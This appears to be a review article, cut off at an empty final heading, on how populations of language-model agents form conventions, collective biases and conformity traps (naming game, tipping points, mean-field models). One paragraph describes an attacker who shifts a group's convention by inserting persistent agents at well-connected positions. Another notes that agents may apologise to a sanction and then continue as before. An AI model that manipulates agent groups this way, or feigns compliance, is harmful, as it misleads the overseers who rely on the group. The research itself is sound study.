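# Alignment of values that emerge in interactions among multiple language model agents

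## What it means for a group of language model agents to have values

A language model is a program that responds to text with more text. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. Alignment is the effort to make such systems act according to what people want and value. Most alignment work has focused on one model at a time. But when many copies of a model, or several different models, talk, trade and work together, the group can develop habits, rules and shared opinions that nobody built into any of them. Whether these fit human values is a separate question from whether each model does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Values Matter* that much alignment research has implicitly assumed that aligning the individual models is enough.

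According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), researchers studied societies of artificial agents for decades before language models. In this earlier agent-based modelling, simple programs followed hand-coded rules, and researchers watched for cooperation, norms or a shared vocabulary across the population. The programs exchanged abstract signals and had no background knowledge of the world. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead. The researchers filled a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, gave each a one-paragraph description, and had ChatGPT produce what the characters said and did. They then told one character that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters passed on the invitation, and a group of them arrived at the right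 time. Later platforms supported thousands of agents, and OASIS, a simulated social media site, supported up to a million. By 2026, agents were also interacting outside the laboratory, in teams that developers set to work and on public platforms such as the agent social network Moltbook. Researchers were also running simulated towns for far longer than Smallville's two days.

### What an agent is, and what passes between agents

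An agent is a language model that runs repeatedly with a prompt, a memory and a set of possible actions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompt, calls the model, reads the answer, carries out any action the answer contains, stores what the agent will need later, and repeats. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any continuity an agent has comes from text that the harness saves and includes in later prompts. Some of that text usually stays fixed, such as the persona, a description of the character the model is playing, while the memories and observations change at every step.

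In Smallville, the part that changed was a plain-English log of everything a character had experienced. Before each step, the software searched the log for entries that were recent, important and relevant to the moment. The model also drew up plans for the day and occasionally condensed entries into broader conclusions. The software added both to the log, where they shaped later behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues write a similar cycle as a formula. Each day an agent receives a bundle of local information, $I$: its own state (its resources and its workplace, for instance), its memory of the last few days, and what it can observe around it. From this the model writes a short assessment of the situation, $z$. The agent also has the messages $M$ that others have sent it. Its action $a$ then follows

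$$a \sim \pi(a \mid z, M, I)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent and the sign $\sim$ means that the action is a draw from a set of probabilities. The same situation can therefore lead to different actions on different days.

Agents influence one another through messages, actions and shared records. A message goes directly into the recipient's prompt. An action changes the world that another agent then observes. In the community that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, one resident can give resources to another or attack it, and a resident who joins a factory changes what everyone working there earns. Agents can read a shared record, such as a public post, a page of rules or a tally of votes, long after it was written. In such a system, all of these influences reach an agent as text in its prompt.

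### How a group changes while its models stay the same

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and running the model does not change them. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish in-context learning, where a model responds to material in its prompt and its weights stay the same, from finetuning, which changes the weights. If the weights of every agent in a population (a set of interacting agents that run on one or more models) stay fixed, any lasting change in the group must be a change in the agents' memories, in the messages and records they read, or in how many agents currently hold each position.

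Agents can change a group's behaviour a lot just by changing what is in each other's memories. Imagine a large population of agents that greet each other with either "hello" or "good day". Each agent remembers five greetings, drawn at random from the latest round, and nine times out of ten uses whichever was more common among them. Suppose that by luck 60 per cent of current greetings are "hello". Each agent then has about a 68 per cent chance of remembering more "hello"s than "good day"s, and in the next round the share of "hello" rises to about 65 per cent. It rises to 71 and then 78 per cent in the following rounds, and levels off near 89. Each agent still responds to its memory exactly as it did at the start, but the memories now tend to contain more "hello"s.

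If the memories and shared records were erased, this population would return to its original state. A test of the model on its own would not detect the shift. However, developers can train a model on logs of its own interactions, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as one of the attractions of the technology. A temporary state of the group can then end up in the model's weights.

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people cooperate, gossip and punish. When agents converge on a norm, it may have emerged from their interaction, or the models may have reproduced it from this training data, and often both will be partly true. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell these two sources apart.

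### Convention, norm and value

A convention is a shared choice among equally good options. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it.

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, usually backed by approval or sanctions. For example, skiers on a managed hill stay inside the marked runs. The layout makes that the easiest route, but the ski patrol also acts against people who leave them, and other skiers may disapprove.

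A value is a general priority that guides choices across many situations. For example, someone who puts security first may save more money and turn down a better-paid job at an unstable firm, two decisions that are otherwise unrelated.

The ski hill example comes from *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), which proposes a test for norms that can be applied to software without assuming that software has a human psychology. It defines a norm as a regularity in a group's behaviour that the members maintain by affecting one another, and that could have settled differently. To maintain it, the members must be able to influence each other, each must act as if something is at stake for it, and others must be able to raise or lower that stake. Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same pool are not following a norm, because the landscape explains their behaviour.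 Trading firms that race to be milliseconds faster do react to one another, but their race isn't a norm either, because it can only run towards the highest possible speed.

The definition suggests three tests. A researcher can check whether the agents' behaviour becomes less varied over time, whether the regularity disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish each other, and whether rerunning the system produces a different outcome. A pattern that persists without rewards and punishments may still meet the definition if the same community enforced it earlier. Anagnou and Salge would class some conventions as norms, since failing to match others can itself disadvantage an agent. The distinction still seems useful, because breaking a convention causes a mismatch, while breaking a norm draws reproach.

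An agent can have values in this sense without caring about anything. Saying that an agent values security describes a pattern in its choices. Anagnou and Salge write only of agents acting as if something matters, and Park and colleagues say that their descriptions of agents doing things are shorthand and don't imply genuine agency.

The values of a group of language model agents can mean the values its members hold or the values reflected in what the group does as a body, whatever its members profess. For the first sense, Zhang and colleagues use the term prevalence, the probability that a randomly chosen agent holds a given value. A prevalence of 0.2 for benevolence in a community of 25 means that about five agents are benevolent. The values of the members can differ from those reflected in the group's actions. For example, every agent in a village might rank the welfare of others first,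 while the village follows a rule that shares food only among residents who were present on the first day. An agent who arrived later would starve even though all its neighbours were benevolent.

### Two ways of describing human values

To compare agents with people, researchers need a description of what people value. Two frameworks from social science recur in this field.

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life. He derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival of groups.

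| Value | Goal | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
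| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is in frequent contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

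People generally differ in how they rank these ten values, and a person's ranking is their value profile. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, pursuing one's own success is compatible with seeking power but tends to conflict with helping others. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) adds that trade-offs among the competing values relevant to a situation guide action. A list of things an agent says it approves of is therefore weak evidence of its values, and a choice in which it had to give something up is better evidence. Schwartz reports support for the circle in samples of people from 67 nations, but a language model's answers may not follow the same pattern.

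The other framework comes from the World Values Survey, a network of social scientists who have given a standard questionnaire to national samples since 1981. Its latest completed round, run jointly with the European Values Study, covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the latter's *new dataset versions*. The next round began in January 2024.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to the World Values Survey to two axes, described in the survey's *Values Change the World*. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies near the traditional end emphasize religion, parent-child ties, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce and abortion. Secular-rational societies put less weight on these things and are more accepting of divorce and abortion. The second axis runs from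 survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those near the self-expression end give priority to well-being, tolerance, the environment and a say in decisions.

Schwartz's scheme ranks priorities within a person, whereas these axes place whole societies, and a society's position is an average that can hide much disagreement. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents the long drift towards secular and self-expressive answers as an "emancipatory moral progression", and critics object that the map makes poorer and formerly Soviet countries look inferior. Giving secular and self-expressive answers does not bring a group of agents closer to the values of people who live elsewhere on the map.

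### Three yardsticks for an aligned group

Researchers who call a group of agents aligned, or misaligned, can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the group's position matches what its members prefer when each is tested alone, before any contact with the others. This standard is the easiest to apply because it needs no data about humans, but it doesn't assess whether the members' preferences were good.

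If human values are the standard, the group should match the values of real people, including how those values are distributed. Matching the average is not enough, because on a five-point question, a population split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as one in which everyone answers 3, though life in the two would be very different. Deciding which people to match is harder. A group of agents can also match people too closely by reproducing their prejudices.

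The conduct yardstick asks whether people would accept the group's actions and their effects. It is probably the closest to what most people care about and the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what is acceptable and some effects take a long time to show. Agents' statements are a poor substitute for evidence of their conduct. Anagnou and Salge caution that agents may respond to a sanction with an apology and a promise, then carry on as before. They also cite a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align AI systems with the norms appropriate to their roles rather than with human preferences, which would put more emphasis on this yardstick.

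Suppose a town asks ten agents how to spend a small grant. When asked separately, four favour a park, three favour longer clinic hours, two favour a bus route and one favours saving the money. The residents are divided in the same proportions, and none of them would object to any of the four options. The agents then discuss the question. Because the park has a slight lead, each agent reads more arguments for it than for any other option, and after a few rounds all ten support it.

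The group passes the conduct yardstick because a park is a good use of the money. It fails the human yardstick because the residents are split four ways and the agents no longer are. Six of the ten agents would have to change their answer to restore the original spread. The result on the member yardstick is mixed, since the group's decision matches the most common choice among its members beforehand, but six of them now hold a position they would not have taken alone.

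How much this matters depends on what the agents are for. If the town wanted a committee to pick one project, the agents needed to reach a single answer. If it wanted the ten agents to stand in for its residents in a consultation, the discussion erased the differences of opinion that the town was trying to learn about.

A group can also match its members or match humans and still act in ways that many people would object to. Suppose ten agents would each hide a budget shortfall from the public when asked alone, and they then hide it together. The group matches its members perfectly but fails when judged by its conduct. Similarly, if most landlords in the town turn newcomers away, agents that reject newcomers at the same rate match human behavior, but many people, especially the newcomers, would not accept it.

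## How agents settle on shared conventions, and how the group acquires a bias

Researchers have run an experiment with real language models that resembles the previous section's example, in which a small lead for "hello" grew until most agents used it. The experiment uses the naming game, which has served since the 1990s to study how a group without a leader comes to share a vocabulary. The players were first simple programs and later human volunteers. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced them with language model agents. Agents in the game coordinate only by choosing labels, so researchers can follow their choices closely enough to see where a group's preference comes from.

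### The naming game

Each population had 24 agents, all running the same model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At every step the software paired two agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a pool of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the two picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.

An agent's prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise its own points, and a record of both players' choices and the resulting points in its last five meetings. The researchers described the game as one between "Player 1" and "Player 2", without mentioning a population or that partners changed between meetings. They also shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so that agents would not favour a letter because it always came first. Agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but were given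 none to seek agreement across the group.

In its first meeting, an agent has no earlier results to guide its choice, so with ten letters available most pairs fail to match. If an agent picks F and its partner picks J, the agent's next prompt includes the loss of 50 points, and it may try J. By chance, some letters soon appear in more memories than others. Agents that pick these letters match more often, so they keep picking them. For a while several letters are about equally common, and then one of them quickly takes over.

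Populations of each of the four models settled on a shared letter. Three of the models did so by about round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. In the research group's later papers, a round consists of as many pairings as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, each agent had about thirty meetings by round 15. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds, and consensus also emerged when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

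### A preference that no agent started with

Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten were equally good and each should have won about one run in ten. The letters that won most often differed between models.

One possible cause of the group's bias is individual bias, a preference that agents have before they interact. When the pool held the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents strongly favoured A on their first choice, and their populations settled on A. With the ten-letter pool, which left out A, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no measurable preference on their first choice, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others.

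To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M. On their first choice, agents of all four models picked M between 48 and 51 per cent of the time. Yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 populations in 36, and Claude populations in 26. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about one time in twelve, so the evidence of a bias in Claude populations is weak. The researchers call a whole population's tendency to favour one letter a collective bias, and they call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

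The explanation lies in how agents respond to what they remember. For Llama 3.1, the researchers measured how often an agent picks each letter after one meeting and after two. An agent repeats its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switches to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Neither habit favours M, and if anything, the two together favour Q very slightly.

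The bias appears after only two meetings. For example, 800 Llama 3.1 agents might each meet one partner, then another, and then make a third choice.

In the first meeting, half the agents choose M and half choose Q. Random pairing leaves 200 agents that matched on M, 200 that matched on Q, 200 that chose M and met a partner that chose Q, and 200 that chose Q and met a partner that chose M.

In the second meeting, nearly all of the 400 agents that matched keep their letter, and nearly all of the 400 that failed to match swap. The swaps cancel out, so about 400 agents again choose M and about 400 choose Q. Each agent is equally likely to meet a partner that chose M or one that chose Q, which produces eight histories with about 100 agents each.

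These eight histories form four pairs of mirror images, identical except that M and Q have changed places. An agent with no preference would treat both versions alike. Llama 3.1 does not:

| What happened in the two meetings | Version leaning to M: agents per 100 that pick M next | Mirror image: agents per 100 that pick Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Matched twice on the same letter | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Failed, switched to this letter, then matched on it | 100.0 | 99.6 |
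| Matched on this letter, then failed with it | 15.9 | 6.4 |
| Failed with this letter, switched away, then failed again | 84.8 | 45.1 |

In every row, the agents favor M at least slightly. The last row matters most, because there an agent that started with M, gave it up and failed again returns to M about 85% of the time, while an agent that did the same with Q returns to Q only about 45% of the time.

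Across all eight groups, about 451 of the 800 agents choose M the third time and 349 choose Q. Without the asymmetry, 400 would have chosen each. About 40 of the 51 extra choices for M come from agents that failed twice.

The lead then grows by itself. When 56 per cent of agents choose M, about 32 per cent of random pairs match on M and 19 per cent match on Q. More agents therefore enter their next meeting remembering a success with M than with Q, and agents almost always repeat a success. In the actual game, agents do not all play at the same pace, so some meet partners with much more experience. Flint Ashery and colleagues expect this to strengthen the bias, because experienced agents are more likely to favour M already.

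These agents have no preference when their memory is empty, but they respond unevenly to certain histories that come up repeatedly during play, so calling them unbiased is a little misleading. This bias would be hard to test for in advance. A tester who looked only at the first choice would find no bias, and one who looked at the second would predict the wrong winner, since agents pick M only 48.7 per cent of the time at that point. A reliable prediction requires knowing both how the model responds to each memory and how often each memory comes up during play.

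Nobody has explained why Llama 3.1 treats the mirror images differently. The researchers also tested a version of the model from before its developers tuned it to follow instructions. When the names were two random strings, this version also clearly favored one of them by its second choice, so a bias of this kind can arise without that tuning.

### How many holdouts it takes to overturn a convention

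Agents that always play the same name can break an established convention if there are enough of them. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one name, then added a committed minority that only played the other. The whole population switched to the minority's name if the number of committed agents was above a certain threshold, and otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

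| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero threshold means that a Llama 3.1 population that starts in full agreement on Q switches to M without any outside push. The highest threshold, 67 per cent, is a majority. Claude's equal thresholds fit with its weak lean towards M. The Llama 3 figures are less certain than the rest, as they come from three runs rather than ten, and those agents remembered three meetings rather than five. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent.

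Smaller models' tipping points do not cluster around the human figure either. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. He could estimate a tipping point for seven. Two tipped when 20 per cent of agents were committed, and five needed 30 per cent or more.

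These thresholds all apply to populations in which any agent can meet any other. In real systems, some agents have many more contacts than the rest. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks of this kind, using the recorded responses of four models. The median threshold across models and word pairs was about 3 per cent when the committed agents had the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the least connected positions. Most of the models were also easier to tip on a sparse network than in a population where all agents could meet.

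This is a weakness for anyone who relies on a group of agents to keep to a convention. An attacker could change the convention by adding agents that keep repeating their position where many others will meet them, without breaking into the existing agents or sending them hidden instructions. Because the threshold varies so much with the model, the convention and the network, it is not safe to assume the 25 per cent found in people. The threshold was much lower for a Llama 3 population that had settled on Q.

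### Why larger groups become predictable

Running a language model for every choice takes a lot of computation, which limits how many agents researchers can study. In the naming game, however, an agent's choice depends only on its memory, and with two words and five remembered meetings there are just 1,365 possible memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the same research group (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word for each possible memory. They then simulated large populations by looking up these probabilities. In the cases they checked, the results closely matched those of populations running live models.

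The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For names, the researchers used eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In populations of 24 agents, interaction changed the initial preferences of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents in three ways. It strengthened a preference for "Mexican" over "American", created a preference for "African" over "White" where the agents had been neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay".

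Models whose agents have similar preferences when tested alone can also form populations that settle on different words. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to settle on "his".

Flint and colleagues call such gaps collective misalignment. The term fits when the group is judged against its individual members, but the gaps are little evidence of how well the group matches human values. In this game the words are only labels, and an agent that picks "African" to match its partner expresses no view about Africans. The same mechanism would matter more if agents were settling how to refer to a job applicant whose sex they did not know.

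Larger groups settled on the strong word more often. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, then 0.981, then 1.00 as the population grew. Past some size, every population that reaches consensus settles on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the bias. The Llama 3.1 reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have missed it.

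Luck explains most of the difference between small and large groups. If each agent has a 56 per cent chance of choosing M, as in the worked example, most of a group of 25 will choose M roughly three times in four, and most of a group of 1,001 will do so practically every time. A few lucky early matches can lead a small group to settle on the weak word. In a large group, the luck averages out and the lopsided responses determine the result.

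To describe what happens when luck plays no part at all, Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation. It treats the population as infinitely large and perfectly mixed, and follows the share of agents that hold each possible memory:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\, x_i x_j - x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is $k$, and the left side is how fast that share changes. The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ meets a partner with memory $j$. $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent leaves the meeting with memory $k$, which depends on the model's recorded probabilities. The double sum is the rate at which agents arrive at memory $k$. The term $-x_k$ is the rate at which they leave it, because every meeting rewrites an agent's memory. Agents whose memory stays $k$ are counted in both terms and cancel out.

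In the simplest case, each agent remembers only its last meeting. An agent acquires the memory "we both chose M" whenever both players choose M. If 56 per cent of all choices are M, this happens in $0.56^2$, or about 0.31, of meetings. If 25 per cent of agents currently have this memory, their share grows at a rate of $0.31 - 0.25 = 0.06$, with time measured in meetings per agent. This growth makes M more common in the next choices, so both players become more likely to choose it.

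The shares stop changing when as many agents arrive at each memory as leave it. In nearly all cases, Flint and colleagues found this balance only where the whole population agreed on one of the two words. They then calculated what would happen if a few agents deviated from such a consensus. The deviation dies out if a number called the largest eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive.

For Llama 3.1 with "White" and "African", the number is −0.453 for a population that agrees on "African" and +0.433 for one that agrees on "White", so a consensus on "White" would not last. For GPT-4o both numbers are negative, so either consensus would last once it existed. Large GPT-4o populations that start with empty memories still always end on "African", because that starting point is in the basin of attraction for "African", the set of starting points from which a population moves towards that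 consensus.

However, large Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", kept using a mix of both words for as long as the simulation ran.

The size threshold also affects whether these conventions count as norms. Anagnou and Salge accept the original naming game as a case of a norm because the agents can reward or punish each other by matching or failing to match, and because different runs end on different names. Above the threshold, the agents can still reward and punish each other, but every run ends the same way, so the convention no longer meets their definition. For someone who deploys thousands of copies of one model, the result would be easier to predict from a simulation, but every deployment with the same setup would acquire the same bias.

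### The data-leakage dispute

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games, including research on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the original experiment may have been reproducing text from their training data rather than developing a new convention.

Barrie and Törnberg also make a narrower objection about the experiment's code. They point to a line that applies the pruning rule from the classic naming game, in which two players who match both discard every other name they know. They argue that if a match automatically favours the same name next time, it is trivial that agents keep choosing it.

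To test for leakage, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any known theory, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the game would converge. GPT-4.1 answered that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice and keep it for the rest of the game. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer could not tell a group that invents a convention from one that acts out a familiar result. They would be more convinced by a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data, though they admit that such a game is hard to devise. They add that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others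 to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the game. They also note that the rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some names win more often than others.

To check for leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models whether the description involved one opponent or a whole population. Every answer was one opponent, so the models seem not to connect the prompt with the research on naming games in populations. The researchers also argue that the advice to "lock in" would prevent a shared convention. If some agents first matched on Q and others on M, and all kept to that choice, the group would stay divided. The populations reached consensus because agents changed their choice after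 failures. In their reply, the researchers also cite results that a memorised script would not produce: committed minorities could overturn a settled convention, Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any pressure, and the favoured names differed between models.

The group-size study makes the pruning objection look weak. Under Flint and colleagues' published memory rule in that study, an agent adds its latest meeting and drops the oldest, but discards nothing extra after a match. Most populations still reached consensus. Pruning is evidently not needed for a convention to form, although how much it contributed in the first experiment remains unclear.

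Barrie and Törnberg have a stronger case about consensus itself. The reply refutes a literal version of "lock in", but a model could also have learned from its training data that copying others is useful. Agents that had learned this would converge, and their convergence would show little more than that they had learned it. This explanation would be hard to rule out for a model trained on most of the public internet.

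Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the collective bias. Nothing in the literature on coordination games implies that Llama 3.1 should prefer M, or that GPT-4o and QwQ-32B should settle on different pronouns. The agents' lopsided responses must come from training in some way, but no agent planned the group's final choice or had it as a goal.

The strongest evidence for this came from network simulations a year after the exchange. Passaro and colleagues kept each model's responses fixed and changed only which agents could meet. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, they settled on "she" over "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, they settled on "he" in 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. The training was identical in both cases, so the pattern of contacts must have caused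 the reversal. Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the agents settled on the same word on every network.

Agents can also reach a convention almost entirely because of biases they bring from training. In five of the small models that Bin Tareaf tested, all of the first twenty pairings matched, always on the first name in the list. When he gave every agent its own random order of names, the five models still converged on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself. But they now needed 75 to 129 pairings instead of 50, the earliest point at which his test could detect a convention. The common list order had hidden this short period of negotiation. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiment. Their answers did not predict their behaviour, which counts against the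 idea that recognition drives the result.

Both sides can therefore be right. Individual agents' habits come from their training, and consensus alone is poor evidence of anything more, but which convention wins, and how easily others can overturn it, depends on how those habits combine in a particular group. A narrower limitation is that the researchers supplied the incentive. Anagnou and Salge point out that agents told they will earn points for matching can be expected to match, and that the game does not show what conventions agents would form without being given a goal.

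The findings also rest on older models. The network study of October 2026 reused responses Flint and colleagues had recorded from GPT-4o and three other models released in 2024 and early 2025, and Bin Tareaf's models were all small. There is little reason to assume that newer models would behave the same way, because even minor settings affect models differently. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a version of the game in which one agent proposes a word and the other answers yes or no. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it slowed consensus in a small version of Llama 3.1 but sped it up in Microsoft's Phi-3. At the lowest temperature, 150 Phi-3 agents had still not agreed on a word after 175,000 pairings.

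## How majority pressure can hold a group against its members' own preference

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching, regardless of which letter they chose. People also follow majorities when they gain nothing by it and can see that the majority is wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Many volunteers gave that answer too. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) studies conformity among models that work together, and *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts the classic visual experiments for models that can process images.

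The majority in Asch's experiment consisted of actors who never changed their answers, but in a population of agents, every agent in the majority may be conforming to the others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that such a group can hold an opinion for a long time even though its members would reject it if the group were evenly split.

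### Fifty agents and two opinions

Each population had 50 agents running the same model, and each agent supported one of two opinions. At every step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The reply replaced the agent's previous opinion. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask anyone to agree. The agents had random two-character names, and the software changed the names and the order of the list at every step.

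The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", and six were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". They tracked each group by its collective opinion,

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents in the group, $N_A$ is the number that support opinion A, and $N_B$ is the number that support opinion B. An even split gives $m = 0$, full agreement on A gives 1, and full agreement on B gives −1. If 15 of 50 agents support A and the rest support B, $m$ is −0.4.

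One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Populations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started out supporting biological sex classification, some runs moved to self-identification and others to biological sex classification. When 45 did, virtually every run ended with nearly all agents supporting biological sex classification.

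This did not happen with every pair or every model. Gemma populations choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" went to renewable energy from every starting point. Populations of Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B also ended on the same option from every starting point when the choice was about gender self-identification.

### Conformity and bias in one formula

To find out why, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at each level of support for A. For almost every model and opinion pair, the results fit the same curve:

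$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that the agent chooses A when the collective opinion is $m$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so $P(m)$ rises from 0 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside magnetic field.

$\beta$ is the strength of conformity. At $\beta = 0$ an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. Suppose an agent has no preference and 75 per cent of the group supports A. At $\beta = 1$ the agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time, close to A's share of support. At $\beta = 2$ it chooses A 88 per cent of the time, well above that share.

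The number $h$ is the individual bias, positive if the agent leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. It works like extra support for one side. With $h = 0.1$, an agent that sees an even split responds as an unbiased agent would to a 55 to 45 split in favour of A.

The table shows the formula's results for agents with $\beta = 2$ and two strengths of bias towards A. Support for A tends to grow when the next agent's chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share of the group, and to shrink when it is lower.

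| Agents supporting A, out of 50 | A's share | Chance that the next agent chooses A, $h = 0.1$ | Chance that the next agent chooses A, $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 14% | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 40% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 25 | 50% | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| 40 | 80% | 94.3% | 97.3% |

With the weaker bias, a group that starts evenly split moves to A. A group that starts with only seven supporters of A moves further away from it, even though all 50 agents lean towards A. With the stronger bias, the chance is higher than the share in every row, so the group moves to A from any of these starting points. It moves slowly when the share is near that in the second row, because the chance there is only slightly higher.

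### The condition for a trap

A group is in balance when the chance of choosing A equals A's share. The share is $(1+m)/2$, and setting this equal to $P(m)$ gives

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

The balance is stable only if small disturbances die out. When a few extra agents happen to choose A, $m$ rises, and the right-hand side must rise by less. Its slope at a balance point, $\beta(1-m^2)$, must therefore be below 1.

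If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the group has one balance point, on the side its members favour. If $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is weak, the group has a stable balance point on each side and an unstable one between them, from which it will move one way or the other. As the bias gets stronger, the unstable point moves towards the stable point on the disfavoured side until the two meet and disappear.

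Where they meet, the slope is exactly 1, so $m^2 = 1 - 1/\beta$. Putting this value of $m$ into the balance equation and solving for $h$ gives the strongest bias that a group can be held against. A stable state opposed to the bias exists if $\beta > 1$ and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

where arctanh is the inverse of tanh. For $\beta = 2$ the limit is $0.707 - 0.441$, or about 0.266.

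A bias of 0.1 is within this limit. A group of 50 that starts near full support for B then settles at about $m = -0.93$, with roughly two agents supporting A at any moment, though not necessarily the same two. The unstable point is at about $m = -0.20$, or 20 supporters of A, so the group would leave this state only if about 18 more agents happened to choose A at around the same time. Physicists call such a state metastable because chance would eventually end it in a finite group, though that could take extremely long.

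A bias of 0.3 is beyond the limit. The same group then has no stable state near B and returns to A.

### How many opinions a group can be trapped in

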